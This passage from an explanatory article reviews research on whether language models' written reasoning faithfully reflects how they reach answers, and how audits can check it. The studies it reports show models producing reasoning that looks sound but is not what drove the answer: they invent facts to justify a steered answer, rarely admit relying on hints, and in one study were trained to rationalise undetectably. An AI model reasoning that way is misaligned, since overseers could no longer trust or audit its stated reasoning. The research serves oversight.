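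Z3 also verifies only the translation of a sentence, so a faulty step passes if GPT-4o-mini translates it into a valid formula. A solver can confirm that 84 is not above 90, but the premise check, which depends on a language model's judgement, must determine whether the figure in the note is 84.

Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned three models on the corrected traces. Without a solver, the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B answered 68.1% of the questions correctly, versus 56.8% with LogicTrack. But its steps passed verification less often, which made its reasoning harder to audit.

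### Audits by people

A program cannot check some kinds of evidence. In *DecepGPT*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to classify people in short videos as truthful or deceptive. Every output has four fields in a fixed order: video cues, audio cues, reasoning and prediction. The model was right 73.2% of the time on clips from a game show and between 61% and 64% of the time on two laboratory datasets.

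The researchers audited 100 randomly chosen reports by hand, comparing each with the original video. They couldn't rely on the written reference descriptions, because a cue may be real even if no annotator mentioned it. They first decided whether the cues were correct, misdescribed or invented. They then classified the reasoning as correct, logical but based on a false cue, incoherent, or based only on the sound or only on the picture. With separate fields, they could distinguish an invented gesture from a bad inference about a real one.

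Such an audit can confirm that a speaker looked away, but not that looking away is a sign of lying or that it led the model to its prediction. The reports used in training end with the known correct label, so the model learned to write reasoning that leads to a given verdict.

People can at least apply a scheme like this consistently. In *Strengthening Human-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Integrity in LLMs*, Zhou, Adeseye and colleagues (2026) had two researchers rate how well models explained their detection of network attacks. The researchers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was above 0.80, where 1 is perfect. But two reviewers can both find an explanation convincing and be wrong about how the model reached its answer.

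### A complete form can be a rationalisation

A model might decide on a score of 2 when it reads the patient's note and then fill in three checks that fit. This is more obvious when the model reasons freely before filling in the template, as *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) does when its structured format keeps failing, but it can also happen when the template comes first.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple statistical probe could predict a model's final answer from its internal activations before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers pushed the activations toward another answer, the model's answer changed. The model then sometimes invented facts to support the wrong answer, or drew a conclusion that didn't follow from what it had written.

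An audit could catch some of these traces, since an invented heart rate won't match the note. A rationalisation of a correct answer is much harder to detect. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers trained a model to rationalise by giving it the answer in advance. They taught it to write the same reasoning text that they used to train the ordinary model, so a reader could not have told the two models' reasoning apart.

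### Editing a step and watching the answer

Researchers therefore test faithfulness by altering the trace. In the patient example, they could change the heart-rate line to "84 is above 90, yes", delete everything after it and let the model continue. A total of 3 would show that the model used the line. A total of 2 would mean that it either ignored the line or corrected the mistake.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted errors in free chain-of-thought on questions that the model had originally answered correctly. Gemma-2-9B followed the planted error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. Its ordinary accuracy fell in the same order, from 86.5% on GSM8K to 57.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, so the written steps seem to matter more when the task is harder for the model.

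The kind of error seems to matter too. On multistep arithmetic, Gemma followed 64.5% of altered numbers but only about a fifth of misleading statements in words. This difference is hard to reconcile with Jia and Mu's view that task difficulty explains nearly all the variation in their results.

A model that recovers from a planted error in its trace may have read the error and corrected it. They therefore go too far in concluding that a trace carries no signal on easy tasks because the model ignores it. When they asked a language model to separate cases of ignoring the error from cases of correcting it, the share classed as ignoring it ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how they worded the instructions.

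### Removing a step

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models, including several leading models of the time. They removed one sentence of the reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. On GSM8K, the answer changed 8.8% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, but 87.5% for o4-mini and over 90% for two DeepSeek-R1 models. They conclude that most of the models write decorative reasoning and that training with reinforcement learning makes it genuine.

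Another possible explanation for the low figures is that the model solved the problem again instead of relying on the reasoning it was shown. When GPT-5.4 saw only one sentence of its reasoning, it still gave its original GSM8K answer 80% of the time, which would hardly be possible unless the question was still in the prompt. To avoid such re-solving, Jia and Mu made the model continue from the altered trace.

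The high figures for o4-mini are also doubtful. One task was to label film reviews as positive or negative. Given one sentence of its reasoning, o4-mini repeated its original label only 1.6% of the time, although guessing would have produced it about half the time. Missing or unreadable replies counted as changed answers would explain this better than faithful reasoning would.

In one of their smaller tests, they asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary. The model wrote more steps, but removing one changed its answer about as often as before (15.4% against 14.1%). A template field for justifying a step may therefore produce a justification without making the model depend on that step.

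A step's position may also affect how much it influences the answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts steps at different points in a chain to find where they influence the answer most. Basu and Chakraborty cite work in which steps stopped influencing the answer after 70% to 85% of the chain. If templates behave the same way, a verification field at the end will have little effect on the answer.

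### Looking inside the model

Editing the text can't show whether the model used a step it wrote itself. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) instead changed the model's internal activations at the position of a step. If the model relies on the step, its answer should switch to a specific alternative known in advance.

The answer switched for 76.9% of the steps in Qwen3-4B, against 11.3% when Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane changed a random position. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it switched for 54.8% of the steps, falling from 68% on two-step problems to 30% on six-step problems. A long template filled by a very small model may therefore be a particularly poor record of how the model reached its answer. They also found that text-editing tests tend to overestimate faithfulness, especially on easier examples.

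### Splitting a question into parts

These experiments mostly use free chain-of-thought, so they don't show whether more structure makes a trace more faithful. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to answering that. It compares three ways for a model related to Claude 1.3 to reason about 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In the first, the model reasons freely. In the second, it writes subquestions and answers in one continuous text, much like a template whose lines it chooses itself. In the third, it answers each subquestion in a separate call that doesn't include the original question.

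| Measure | Free chain-of-thought | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to planted mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Change in accuracy with a biased prompt | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Splitting the question into parts within one text made the answer about three times as sensitive to mistakes in the reasoning, with almost no loss of accuracy. This is the best evidence that a template-like structure can make a model depend more on what it writes. But biased prompts, such as those where the user suggests a wrong answer, misled the model more than they did with free reasoning. Only answering the parts in separate calls gave substantial protection against this bias, and it lowered accuracy by 4.2 points.

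A hospital could apply this to the patient score by checking each rule in its own call, with only that rule and the note. The heart rate check then couldn't depend on the other checks or on a total the model had already reached. The full comparison used a model that is now more than three years old, and nobody has repeated it on current models.

### What an audit can do with a partly faithful trace

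An audit can be useful even if the trace is unfaithful. In Leng and colleagues' test, the missing checks predicted wrong answers whether or not the model had used its trace. A nurse can compare "84" with the patient's note and correct it without knowing how the model produced it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also cites two 2025 studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well, which gives some reason for optimism about difficult tasks.

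A developer can also make the answer depend on the audited steps. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a format in which each claim cites the passages that support it. A verifier judges the claim twice, once with those passages and once with them blacked out. If the claim looks equally well supported both times, the passages add no support. A program then derives the answer using only the claims that passed. For the patient score, the program would ignore the model's total and add up the verified checks itself. The model could still have filled in a check to fit a predetermined score, but to change the result it would have to misread the note or misapply a rule, and an audit can find both errors.

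This works for tasks in which a program can calculate the answer from the steps. When the last step is a judgement, as in DecepGPT, the audit can miss an influence that the model doesn't mention. According to Jia and Mu, Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that when reasoning models relied on a hint, they acknowledged it less than 20% of the time. If the patient's note contained a colleague's opinion that the case was serious, a model could follow that opinion and still fill every field with accurate observations. To check for this, the auditor would have to delete the opinion and run the model again.
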